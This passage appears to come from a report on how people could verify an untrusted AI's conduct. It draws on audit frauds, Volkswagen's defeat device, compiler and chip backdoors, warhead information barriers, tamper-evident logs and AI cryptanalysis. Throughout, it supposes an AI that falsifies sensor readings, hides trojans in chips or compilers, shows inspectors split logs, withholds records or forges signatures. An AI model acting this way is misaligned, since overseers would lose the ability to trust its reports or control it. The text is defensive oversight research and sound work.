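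Wambach's team depended in turn on the firm it was investigating. According to Rödl & Partner's *Wirecard-Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021), the investigators read the audit files on EY's laptops in EY's Berlin office, on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. They left their phones at reception and could not download anything or take screenshots, though they could make notes on their own computers. Their job did not include checking whether the files were complete, and they warned that other documents might have led to different findings. These limits matter less because the files they did see were damaging to EY.

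Germany's audit regulator, APAS, decided in March 2023 that the auditors had breached their professional duties in auditing Wirecard for 2016, 2017 and 2018. It fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, though EY could renew existing contracts (Accounting Today, *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*). APAS also sanctioned five individual auditors. It dropped the cases against seven others because they had given up their licenses (Crowdfund Insider, *EY, the Firm that Mishandled the Wirecard Audit, Banned in Germany*, 2023). APAS did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently (The Irish Times, *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work*, 2023).

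Investors are still trying to get money from EY. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that they could not pursue EY in a combined case about false information given to the market. *Wirecard-Skandal* (Knauth, 2026) explains that Wirecard's management, not EY, had published the false accounts. Investors may still sue EY for breaching its duties as an auditor, and their lawyers want to restart the suspended civil cases.

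The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other managers, Bellenhaus and von Erffa, began in December 2022. Bellenhaus has largely confirmed the charges. Braun says that the Asian business was real and that others stole the profits without his knowledge. In September 2026, the presiding judge said there was no sign that the business had existed and called Braun's account speculation, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Von Erffa also denies being an accomplice. The court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, though that date could slip, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*.

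### Letters sent to the wrong address

In 2003, the Italian food company Parmalat collapsed after Bank of America said a letter confirming an account of about €3.95 billion was a forgery. Kahn reports that Parmalat had also given its auditors, Grant Thornton, an address for confirmation requests that really belonged to one of its own lawyers. An auditor who mails letters to such an address may wrongly believe that she controls the request and the reply.

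Russell Wasendorf, who ran the American commodities broker Peregrine Financial Group, used the same trick. He rented a post office box in his bank's name and answered the requests sent there. The $215 million fraud came to light in 2012, when the broker's regulator switched to an electronic network that sent its requests directly to the bank.

Kahn's main source on these cases, Brian Fox, founded the company that runs this network, so he has an interest in blaming confirmation by post. But he also says that some fraudsters deliberately choose obscure foreign banks outside the network, which is its main weakness. The banks Wirecard named were outside it too. A company that picks its own bank therefore has some control over what evidence can exist.

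### Cars that recognized the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed the official emissions test without anyone forging a result. In the test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software, a defeat device under American law, detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

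The tester owned the instruments and the readings were correct, but a car with the device was about as likely to pass as a clean one. Passing was therefore almost no evidence that a car was clean.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The study was for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, generally stayed within it. The council had expected the cars sold in America to do well and wanted to use them as an example for Europe.

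Volkswagen blamed technical faults for its diesel cars' high emissions and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, after American regulators had threatened not to approve its next models. It had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

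The road test worked because the software could not distinguish it from ordinary driving. More capable cheating software might have detected the heavy equipment in the trunk.

### Why auditors did not look further

Companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor may lose a client by wrongly accusing it of fraud, but may never face consequences for overlooking a real fraud.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an auditor notices something odd and thinks there is a 5% chance of fraud. If she challenges an honest client, there is a 20% chance that it will leave, costing her firm ten years' fees. The expected cost of a challenge is 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9 years' fees. If there is a fraud and she says nothing, there is a 50% chance that it will come out in time to hurt her firm, costing it 50 years' fees. The expected cost of silence is 0.05 × 0.5 × 50 = 1.25 years' fees. Her firm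 does better if she keeps quiet, even if the fraud would cost investors a thousand times the firm's annual fee.

A rule that every auditor must confirm every large bank balance makes it easier to ask for confirmation, because the client has no reason to take a routine question as an accusation. The auditor is in a harder position when she gets a strange answer, as EY did in 2016. Following it up means doubting the client's explanation while the client, facing a deadline to publish its accounts, presses her to finish. When EY finally reported its findings in June 2020, Wirecard's chairman asked several times whether they were true. Orth said it was clear that the news would "pull the plug" on the company.

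Auditors also defer to people who know the business better than they do. Wirecard's arrangements in Asia were complicated, and its managers always had an explanation. Asking them was quicker than asking a stranger in Singapore, and it probably felt like ordinary diligence.

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from pollution audits. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of them exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors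 were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it does not show how much each one contributed. People could make the same changes when they hire human inspectors to check an AI, but it is less clear how a fixed fee would affect an AI inspector.

### How often do confirmations catch fraud?

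Auditors seem to uncover few of the frauds that come to light, though the available figures do not single out confirmations. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, reported in 2024 that external audits first uncovered 3% of the cases its members described, while tips uncovered 43%. Many of those cases were thefts by employees, which audits are not mainly designed to find. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that auditors uncovered about 10% of large frauds at American companies between 1996 and 2004.

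Such figures leave out frauds that nobody has found, and frauds that people decided not to attempt because they expected the auditor to write to the bank. Confirmations may therefore be more useful than they appear.

Regulators have since tightened the rules. A new American standard on confirmations applies to accounts for financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. Auditors must confirm cash that others hold for the company, or check it directly in records kept by a knowledgeable outsider. The old standard had no specific requirement for cash. If auditors use an electronic intermediary, they must also consider whether the company could override the intermediary's controls.

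The revised international standard on fraud, ISA 240, came out in 2025 and applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. It requires auditors to stay skeptical throughout the audit and to say more in their published reports on listed companies about the fraud risks they dealt with.

Neither standard solves the problem EY had with Citadelle. An auditor still has to decide which outsider knows the facts and whether that outsider is independent of the company. If she accepts a trustee the company chose and pays, she can follow the procedure correctly and still receive a document the company wrote.

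## Can a measuring device be trusted if someone else made it?

A verifier who takes her own measurements doesn't need a trustee's letter, but she does need an instrument, which somebody else probably made. Suppose people bought new air samplers for the nerve-agent factories, installed them and read the displays in person. The AI could still control what the displays showed if it had designed the samplers' chips or written their software.

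### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into an executable, the long string of numbers that the computer runs. Anyone checking a program for hidden functions normally reads the source code, because reading the executable of a large program is impractical.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to defeat this check. The attack has three steps:

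1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognizes the program that checks passwords. When the compiler translates this program, it makes it accept an extra password known only to the attacker.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognizes the compiler's own source. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and use the current version to produce the next one. When the altered compiler produces the next version, it inserts both pieces of hidden code.
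3. The attacker deletes both additions from the source code. Anyone who reads the source now will find nothing wrong, but each new version of the compiler will still contain them.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes it safe to use code from people one doesn't trust. He warned that such tricks would be even harder to detect at lower levels, like the microcode that controls a processor. A sampler could likewise have clean source code but an executable that ignored nerve agent.

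### Wheeler's test

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect the attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It requires a second compiler, preferably one unrelated to the suspect. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler supposedly came from translating its own source code. The test then goes like this:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new executable. Its bytes differ from the suspect's, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave the same way.
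2. Use this new executable to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with the suspect executable.

If the suspect has not been tampered with, the two match exactly, because the suspect and the executable from step 1 follow the same instructions and produce identical translations. If the suspect contains Thompson's hidden code, the two differ, because nothing in steps 1 and 2 would have inserted it.

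Wheeler applied the test to four compilers. It exposed one that was known to be corrupt, and it worked on GCC, a large compiler in wide industrial use. The first comparison failed for tcc, a small compiler, but Wheeler traced the differences to two ordinary programming errors. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

The test assumes that the second compiler contains no hidden code that affects these particular translations. The computer that runs the test and the program that compares the results must be trustworthy too. Proving that an ordinary compiler has no such hidden code is very difficult, so Wheeler suggests relying on diversity, because an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. Repeating the test with a third or fourth compiler makes that even harder. Old compilers are especially useful because their makers could hardly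 have planned an attack on a compiler that did not exist yet, but the verifier has to be sure that her copy is old. If one AI had written every current compiler, they might all contain the same hidden code and pass the test together, so people would have good reason to keep a few compilers from before the AI.

A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code. Someone still has to read the source code to find out whether it is harmless.

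### Trojans in chips

A hardware trojan is a hidden change to a chip that makes it misbehave under conditions the attacker chose. It might leak a secret key or make an air sampler report contaminated air as clean. Software updates cannot remove it.

Most companies that design chips pay other companies to manufacture them, which gives attackers many opportunities. A trojan can enter the design through a dishonest employee, corrupted design software or a ready-made block of circuitry from an outside supplier. After the designers finish, someone can alter the files on their way to the factory, tamper with the manufacturing process or swap chips during shipping. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one person with access to the files may be enough to insert a trojan, since everyone else at the factory could make the altered chip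 without knowing it.

Ordinary tests can easily miss a hardware trojan. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that engineers write these tests to find particular manufacturing faults in the intended design, not additions to it. A trojan may also activate only on a rare trigger. If it responds to a single value of a 64-bit number, testing a billion random values every second for a year would have a 0.17% chance of setting it off.

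Dorschel and colleagues designed a trojan that makes a small processor stop protecting restricted memory from ordinary programs. They replaced a handful of logic cells, the standard building blocks of a chip, with others that looked the same in electron microscope images. They did not manufacture the chip. Anyone who tested the memory protection would notice that it had failed, and keeping the trojan inactive until triggered would have taken many more changes.

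AI has made trojans easier to insert. *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help a person choose a weakness in a chip design and modify the design code. All the resulting trojans were valid code, escaped large-scale random simulation and worked when triggered. But random simulation is a weak test for rare triggers, so the result does not show that the trojans would escape better detectors.

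### How well do the defenses work?

Chip makers can compare a finished chip with its design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometers. After the chips were made, one team secretly changed the design files in 40 places so that they no longer matched the chips. The other team stripped the chips from the back, photographed them with an electron microscope and used software to look for differences, finding 37 of the 40.

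| Feature size | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging | Pairs of different cells with identical patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 | 5 |

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* suggested that better images and software might catch the three changes its researchers had missed. Dorschel and colleagues have since found all 40 changes in the same images with a better method. However, the original team made its changes at random, whereas a real attacker could choose cells that look alike. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs of cells that the new method cannot tell apart. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not separate them, because their visible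 patterns are the same. Designers can avoid such cells. Excluding them from the 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%.

Imaging also destroys the chip, and it can't detect a trojan that was already in the design file, because the chip and the file would match.

Side-channel comparison leaves the chip intact. Engineers measure its power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions and compare them with those of a chip they believe to be clean. According to *Two Countermeasures*, this method can typically detect only trojans larger than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the original design. On a chip with a billion transistors, a trojan of fewer than 100,000 transistors would probably go undetected. Designers can add circuits meant to detect tampering, but whoever makes the chip can alter those circuits too.

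Split manufacturing is meant to prevent trojans by having one factory make the transistors and another add some or all of the wiring that connects them. The first factory then has trouble working out what the circuit does or which change would be useful to an attacker. This assumes that the factories don't share what they know, so it would achieve little if the same AI ran both. A trusted foundry is a chip factory controlled or closely supervised by the people who need the chips. They still depend on its staff and machines, and it does nothing about a trojan already in the design.

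Designers can also try to leave an attacker no room for changes. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams strengthened layouts for 7 nm chips against three attackers. Even the most carefully optimized layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

AI can help defenders as well. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a language model's internal representation of design code to train programs that find trojans and the lines containing them. Its dataset has more than 17,000 designs but covers only four families of trojan. *Design for Assurance* (2023) warns that the accuracy of such detectors depends on how complete their training examples are. An attacker might invent a new kind of trojan or practice against known detectors. *TrojanGYM* (2026) already includes a detector in its process for inserting trojans with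 a language model. The verifier would also need a detector that the AI being checked had not built.

### Measuring a warhead without learning its secrets

Arms-control researchers have spent decades studying a case in which neither side trusts the instrument. A future treaty might require a state to dismantle nuclear warheads while inspectors confirm that they are real. Radiation measurements could prove that a warhead is real, but detailed ones would also reveal secrets of its design.

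An information barrier hides the detailed measurement and displays only "pass" or "fail". Some barriers check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object's measurements with a template, which is a set of measurements from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile.

The host has to be sure that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that it reports truthfully and has no hidden switch that lets the host choose the result. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) notes that performance tests cannot detect such a switch, because the device can work correctly in every test and give false results only in actual use. Volkswagen's cars similarly met emissions limits in tests but exceeded them on the road.

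Whoever had the device last could have altered it. Kütt and Glaser (2017) point out in *Vintage Verification* that the host has it last before the measurement and never lets the inspector examine it afterward, since it may still contain secrets. The inspector therefore has to check it beforehand. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously, so that nobody knows which ones to tamper with, and comparing them with a copy from a trusted source. Inspectors can also take apart randomly chosen devices in their own laboratory, but only devices that have not yet measured a warhead.

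Both sides can also build the device together. Britain and Norway began working on one in 2007, using radioactive cobalt-60 as a stand-in for warhead material because Norway has no nuclear weapons. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, they successfully used prototypes in a June 2009 exercise in which Norway played the nuclear state and Britain the inspector. The exercise showed that the two could cooperate on a design, but they were allies and had no real warhead to hide in the exercise.

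Random selection can protect the host too. In a procedure that Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, adopt from earlier work, the inspector supplies n copies of the instrument. The host takes all but two of them apart, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at:

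p = 2 / [n × (n − 1)]

With ten copies, the chance that two altered copies are the two that survive is 2.2%. But if one altered copy is enough to leak a secret, an inspector could alter just one, which would have a 2/n chance of surviving, or 20% with ten copies. The inspector would have to supply 200 copies to bring that down to 1%. These figures assume that the host would recognize an altered copy when it took one apart.

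### An Apple II as an inspector's instrument

Earlier information barriers contained complicated electronics, and one ran Windows XP. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that after thirty years of research, none had satisfied both host and inspector. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Kütt says scientists can "literally check every transistor".

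The processor's age makes it easier to trust, for the same reason that Wheeler prefers old compilers. Its makers are unlikely to have hidden in it a way to cheat in warhead inspections that nobody had yet planned.

The device records gamma rays with a standard detector and sorts them by energy into 12 bins. It then compares the count in each bin, M, with the template's count, T:

χ² = sum over the 12 bins of (M − T)² / T

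If a template bin has 10,000 counts and the new measurement has 10,300, that bin adds 9 to the total. Random variation typically adds about 1 per bin, so a genuine item should score around 12. Kütt and Glaser provisionally set the passing limit at 100.

The genuine item was cobalt-60, and the fake was cobalt-60 with a weak cesium-137 source added. The device clearly separated 150 measurements of the genuine item from 150 of the fake. At the radiation levels expected in a real inspection, each measurement would take two to three minutes.

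The prototype stops after 262,144 counts, so an inspector with a stopwatch could estimate the source's strength. Tolk had warned about this kind of leak, and a finished device would need to conceal how long it had been counting. Kütt and Glaser also deferred the question of how to confirm that a supposedly old chip is genuine. The detector and the two circuit cards they added to the computer would need checking too.

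Kowitt and colleagues use a circuit with no processor or software. It has about 500 parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each about a centimeter across. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of certain energies, and neutrons of different energies reach the detector at different times. The circuit counts neutrons during a period that corresponds to energies uranium-235 absorbs, then during one that corresponds to energies it does not. The ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors. Only 15 of the parts carry the detailed signal, which makes leaks easier to rule out.

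Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on a fake that has the right material in the wrong shape. They acknowledge that someone could tamper with simple parts too, and that they still need a way to authenticate the neutron source, detector and power supply.

### When an AI designs most of the chips

Instruments like these could help people who no longer trust new chips, but only with simple tasks such as counting particles or comparing a reading with a template. They could not check what a modern data center is computing.

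People would also need a supply of trustworthy parts. An AI that ran the chip factories could make a convincing fake 6502 with something extra inside, and buying anonymously would not help if it also ran the shops and warehouses. People could stockpile old chips before an AI gained that control, keep them under guard and use them as replacements when chips failed, but the stock would eventually run out.

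They could also make simple chips themselves. The machines and design software in their factory would probably contain modern chips, so Thompson's problem would recur at every step. The problem ends where people can check the product without a computer. The smallest features of a 6502 measure about 8 microns, which an ordinary light microscope with no electronics can show clearly, and a technician can test a large resistor with a needle meter. Checking a 28 nm chip takes an electron microscope, and people view its images through a computer.

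Even an instrument that nobody has tampered with can give a false reading if the AI controls what it measures. If the design is simple and published, the AI knows exactly what it has to fake, and faking it is easier when the instrument records less. Kowitt and colleagues added the second counting period partly because a host might replace the uranium-235 with a material that absorbs neutrons of all energies. People checking an AI's factories may have fewer secrets to protect than a nuclear state does. If so, they could do without the information barrier and keep the full measurement, which is harder to fake.

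A trustworthy sampler also secures only one link of the channel. In the earlier example with five links, a perfect instrument would lower a violator's chance of controlling at least one link from 41% to only 34%. To lower it much further, people would have to transport, store and interpret the readings without the AI.

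## Can records be kept that the checked party cannot rewrite?

Of those three jobs, storage is the safest to leave to the AI. It can run the archive and hold every reading, as long as people keep a few short codes of their own that would expose any later change.

### A short code for a long record

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, called its hash. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, always produces 256 bits. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a very different one. Cryptographers call two different records with the same hash a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible records than hashes, but a good hash function makes them infeasible to find.

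In a hash commitment, the AI publishes the hash of a record today and hands over the record later. Anyone can then hash the record and check whether the result matches. The hash should reveal nothing about the record in the meantime, but if the record is only a number from 0 to 99, an outsider could hash all 100 possibilities and find the one that matches. The AI therefore adds a long random number to the record before hashing it.

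A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into one, called the root. Suppose a sampler's readings on four nights are 12, 15, 48 and 11. As a toy hash, multiply each reading by 37 and keep the last two digits. To combine two hashes, multiply the first by 3 and the second by 7, add them, and again keep the last two digits. Combining the first two hashes, then the last two, and then the two results gives a root of 90, which the AI publishes. If the AI later changes the third reading from 48 to 13 to hide a release, the recomputed root is 95, which doesn't match the published one.

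| | Original records | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 12, 15, 48, 11 | 12, 15, **13**, 11 |
| Hashes of the readings | 44, 55, 76, 07 | 44, 55, **81**, 07 |
| Hashes of the two pairs | 17, 77 | 17, **92** |
| Root | 90 | **95** |

Anyone who kept the number 90 can see that the archive has changed. To check the third night, an inspector needs only that night's reading, the hash next to it (07) and the hash of the other pair (17), from which she can compute 90. These extra hashes are called an inclusion proof, and their number grows slowly as readings are added. A hundred samplers that each take a reading every minute produce about 52.6 million readings a year, but an inspector can check any one of them against a single root with 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

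The toy version is easy to cheat, since a reading of 148 gives the same root as 48. Nobody has published a way to do this with SHA-256.

### Proving when a record existed

A root is useful only once it is stored where the AI can't change it, with a date people can trust. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a way to date digital files without trusting whoever issued the dates. A service could sign each customer's hash along with the time, but it could also sign a false time to help a customer.

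Their main solution was to link the certificates. Each one contains data from the certificate before it, and each customer also learns who came next. The service cannot postdate a document, because the certificate would need data from requests the service hasn't received yet. It cannot backdate a document either, because the next certificate would have to contain data from the backdated one, and the service has already issued it. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the neighboring customers for theirs, then ask those customers' neighbors.

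Haber and Stornetta found that the only remaining way to cheat was to prepare a fake chain of timestamps so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it. This would be tedious for a person, but an AI could quickly invent a very large number of customers and their correspondence.

In a second scheme, the document's hash determines which witnesses must sign it, so the selection is effectively random. A forger has to keep altering the document until the hash selects only corrupt witnesses. If half of all possible witnesses are corrupt and each document needs 100 signatures, this takes about 10³⁰ attempts. If 90% are corrupt and each document needs 1,000 signatures, it takes about 10⁴⁶. But the scheme fails if the AI runs all the witnesses' computers, however many signatures are required.

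*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed a simpler remedy, which was to combine all of a day's hashes in a tree and print the root in a newspaper advertisement. The newspaper would end up on microfilm in many libraries. The timestamping company Surety says it does this every week in The New York Times. A forger who wanted to change an old record would have to alter every saved copy of the newspaper.

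The newspaper shows that a record existed by the date of publication. A record can also show that it is no older than a certain date, but only if it contains something nobody could have predicted before then. People could roll dice every morning and require the AI to include the result in the day's first record. That would stop the AI from preparing a year of readings in advance, though it could still invent each day's readings that day.

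### Logs that can only grow

The largest system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. A browser recognizes a genuine site by a certificate from one of many certification authorities. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used them to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers developed Certificate Transparency in response to such cases. It puts certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can notice any she didn't request.

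*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies two checks. An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. In the toy example, suppose the log grows to eight readings and the four new ones combine to 41. The new root is 57, the last two digits of 3 × 90 + 7 × 41 = 557. The operator only has to supply the 41, and anyone who kept the old root of 90 can confirm that the two combine to 57.

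Such checks can detect a single wrong bit. In 2021, one got into a log run by the company DigiCert, perhaps because of a cosmic ray. The hashes no longer matched, and DigiCert had to stop using the log for new certificates.

These checks can still miss a split view, in which the operator keeps two logs and shows one to inspectors and the other to everyone else. Both logs can pass every test because each is internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot prevent this and that users therefore have to trust the operator.

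The remedy is to have independent witnesses. Each witness stores the latest root it has seen, requests a consistency proof when the log grows, and signs the new root if the proof is valid. The specification *tlog cosignature* recommends that users require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof. Suppose there are ten witnesses and the quorum is seven. An operator who wants seven signatures on each of two conflicting logs needs at least four witnesses to sign both (7 + 7 − 10 = 4), so three dishonest witnesses are not enough.

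A witness only stores one root per log and checks a short proof, so universities or newspapers in several countries could each run one on old, simple computers. They would need to receive the roots by a route the AI couldn't tamper with. Otherwise, the AI could send the same false root to all of them.

### Spare copies and signed photographs

Hashes can reveal that a record has changed, but they cannot restore the original. If the AI deletes a reading, people will know that something is missing but not what it contained.

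LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system developed at Stanford University, guards against altered records by keeping many copies. Libraries hold their own copies of electronic journals, and their computers regularly poll one another. Each computer hashes its copy together with a fresh random number, so it can't repeat an old answer. If a library's copy disagrees with nearly all the others, the library replaces it with one of theirs. A close vote raises an alarm.

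An attacker who corrupts most of the copies can use the repair process to overwrite the honest ones. In 2003, the project's researchers designed a new voting method that limits how often computers can vote, so that an attack would take years and would probably set off an alarm before it succeeded. But the libraries run the same software, so one flaw could expose them all. An AI's records would be safer if some of the libraries used different software and a few kept copies that were never online.

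Signing a photograph is meant to protect the record from the moment it is made. Under the C2PA standard, backed by companies including Adobe, Microsoft and Sony, a camera can sign each picture and attach information about when and how it was taken. Editing software can add a signed list of changes.

In 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Within weeks, a user found that the camera's multiple-exposure feature could be made to sign a picture from a different camera. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. ElcomSoft, a Russian company, had broken older signing systems from Canon and Nikon in 2010 and 2011. Even a camera with no such flaw will sign a photograph of a screen or a staged scene.

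### What an unchanged record proves

If the hash function is sound and people have the genuine root, an inclusion proof establishes that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. The checked party can still deceive in three ways.

A record that cannot be rewritten may still have been false from the start. If Wirecard had timestamped its forged bank statements, people could have confirmed years later that the statements were unaltered, but not that they were genuine.

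The checked party may also withhold some records. A tipster can publish hashes of all 32 possible sets of winners before five tennis matches, then reveal only the correct one. An AI could likewise log both a real reading and a false clean one for the same night, then reveal whichever suited it. The agreement should therefore require exactly one entry per sampler per minute and treat a gap or duplicate as a possible breach.

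Finally, the verifier may not be looking at the real log. If the AI controls her computer, it can display a green tick whatever the hashes are. She can avoid this by checking the hashes on a simple device of her own, or even with pencil and paper. In 2014, the engineer Ken Shirriff did one of SHA-256's 64 rounds by hand in about 17 minutes. At that rate, hashing a very short record would take about 18 hours.

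Commitments help most when a party doesn't yet know which records it will want to change. Haber and Stornetta call such records "tamper-unpredictable". Their example is a company that timestamps all its documents every day and only later discovers that a few are incriminating. An AI that makes nerve agent on purpose knows at once which readings to falsify. But it may not know what else those readings will reveal, just as North Korea apparently did not foresee what inspectors would learn from plutonium isotopes.

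Falsifying a reading immediately is also harder than doing it at leisure, after seeing what other evidence people have. A clean reading is therefore stronger evidence if the AI had to commit to it at once.

### If the checked party is the better cryptanalyst

All these tools fail if the AI can break the cryptography behind them, and in late 2026 AI found weaknesses that people had missed. Different tools are vulnerable to different weaknesses. Logs and timestamps rely mainly on hash functions. Witnesses and C2PA cameras also rely on digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret code for their messages, protects privacy more than records. An AI that broke it could read inspectors' plans and prepare for their visits.

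On November 30, Anthropic published results from one of its AI models on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two new standards, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. NIST, the US standards agency, chose both to withstand quantum computers. The main result is a quantum attack that needs computing resources that grow much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as certain lattices get larger.

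The attack is far from practical. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) says the attack's advantage appears only for lattices much larger than those in the standards. The Review Group still expects the attack to improve, and recommends continuing the move to the new standards but also combining methods that rest on different mathematics. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

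Separate discoveries are more worrying for records that people keep today. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American officials announced on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

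Outsiders have tried to work out what the companies found. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) studied which methods the US National Security Agency was telling operators to look for, and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very common in signatures and key exchange, were probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The agency still accepted RSA, an older method. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed it.

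If it is right, the witnesses are at risk, because the original format in *tlog cosignature* uses Ed25519, one of the signature methods Valsorda thinks are affected. An AI that could forge these signatures could give each inspector a different log with a full set of approvals that look genuine. transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* says that forgeable signatures would make witnesses useless, and that its team has already added support for ML-DSA.

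### Are the hashes safe?

None of these findings appears to concern hash functions. The parts of the agency's list that Valsorda quotes cover only signatures and key exchange. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, builds signatures entirely from hash functions, so if the weaknesses don't affect it, its hash functions are presumably still sound for that purpose. This is only partial reassurance about timestamps, which, unlike SLH-DSA, are not designed to stay secure if somebody can find collisions.

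Hash functions also have less mathematical structure to exploit, which is a general reason to expect them to last longer than public-key methods. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) contrasts the structure of public-key methods, which a new discovery might exploit, with the "muddle" of functions like SHA-256. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) describes one hash function as essentially a long sequence of simple bit operations, with no larger pattern for an attacker to reason about. He adds that people have already spent thousands of hours attacking such designs.

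Predictions about cryptographic security have a mixed record, though. In July, Aumasson was confident that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme, and the December announcements make that look too optimistic. On November 28, Cook gave a reason to doubt that the laboratories were keeping such a discovery secret, but a week later they said they were. Older hash functions have failed too. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta cited the hash function MD4 as reasonably secure, but by 1996 a cryptographer had found collisions in it. Researchers found collisions in its successor MD5 in 2004 and in SHA-1 in 2017.

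Collisions matter especially when the checked party writes the records. To replace someone else's record, a forger has to match its existing hash, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by brute force with SHA-256. An AI that writes its own records only needs to find two with the same hash, one incriminating and one clean, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. It could log the shared hash and decide later which record to show.

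People can make it harder to find two records with the same hash by restricting what a record may contain. If a reading can take only 10,000 values and everything else in the record is fixed, almost certainly no two possible records share a SHA-256 hash, so even a perfect cryptanalyst would have no collision to find. Haber and Stornetta suggested exploring this kind of protection. Once one hash covers about ten such readings, however, there are enough combinations for collisions to exist. The protection also fails if the AI chooses the random number that hides each reading, so people should choose that number themselves.

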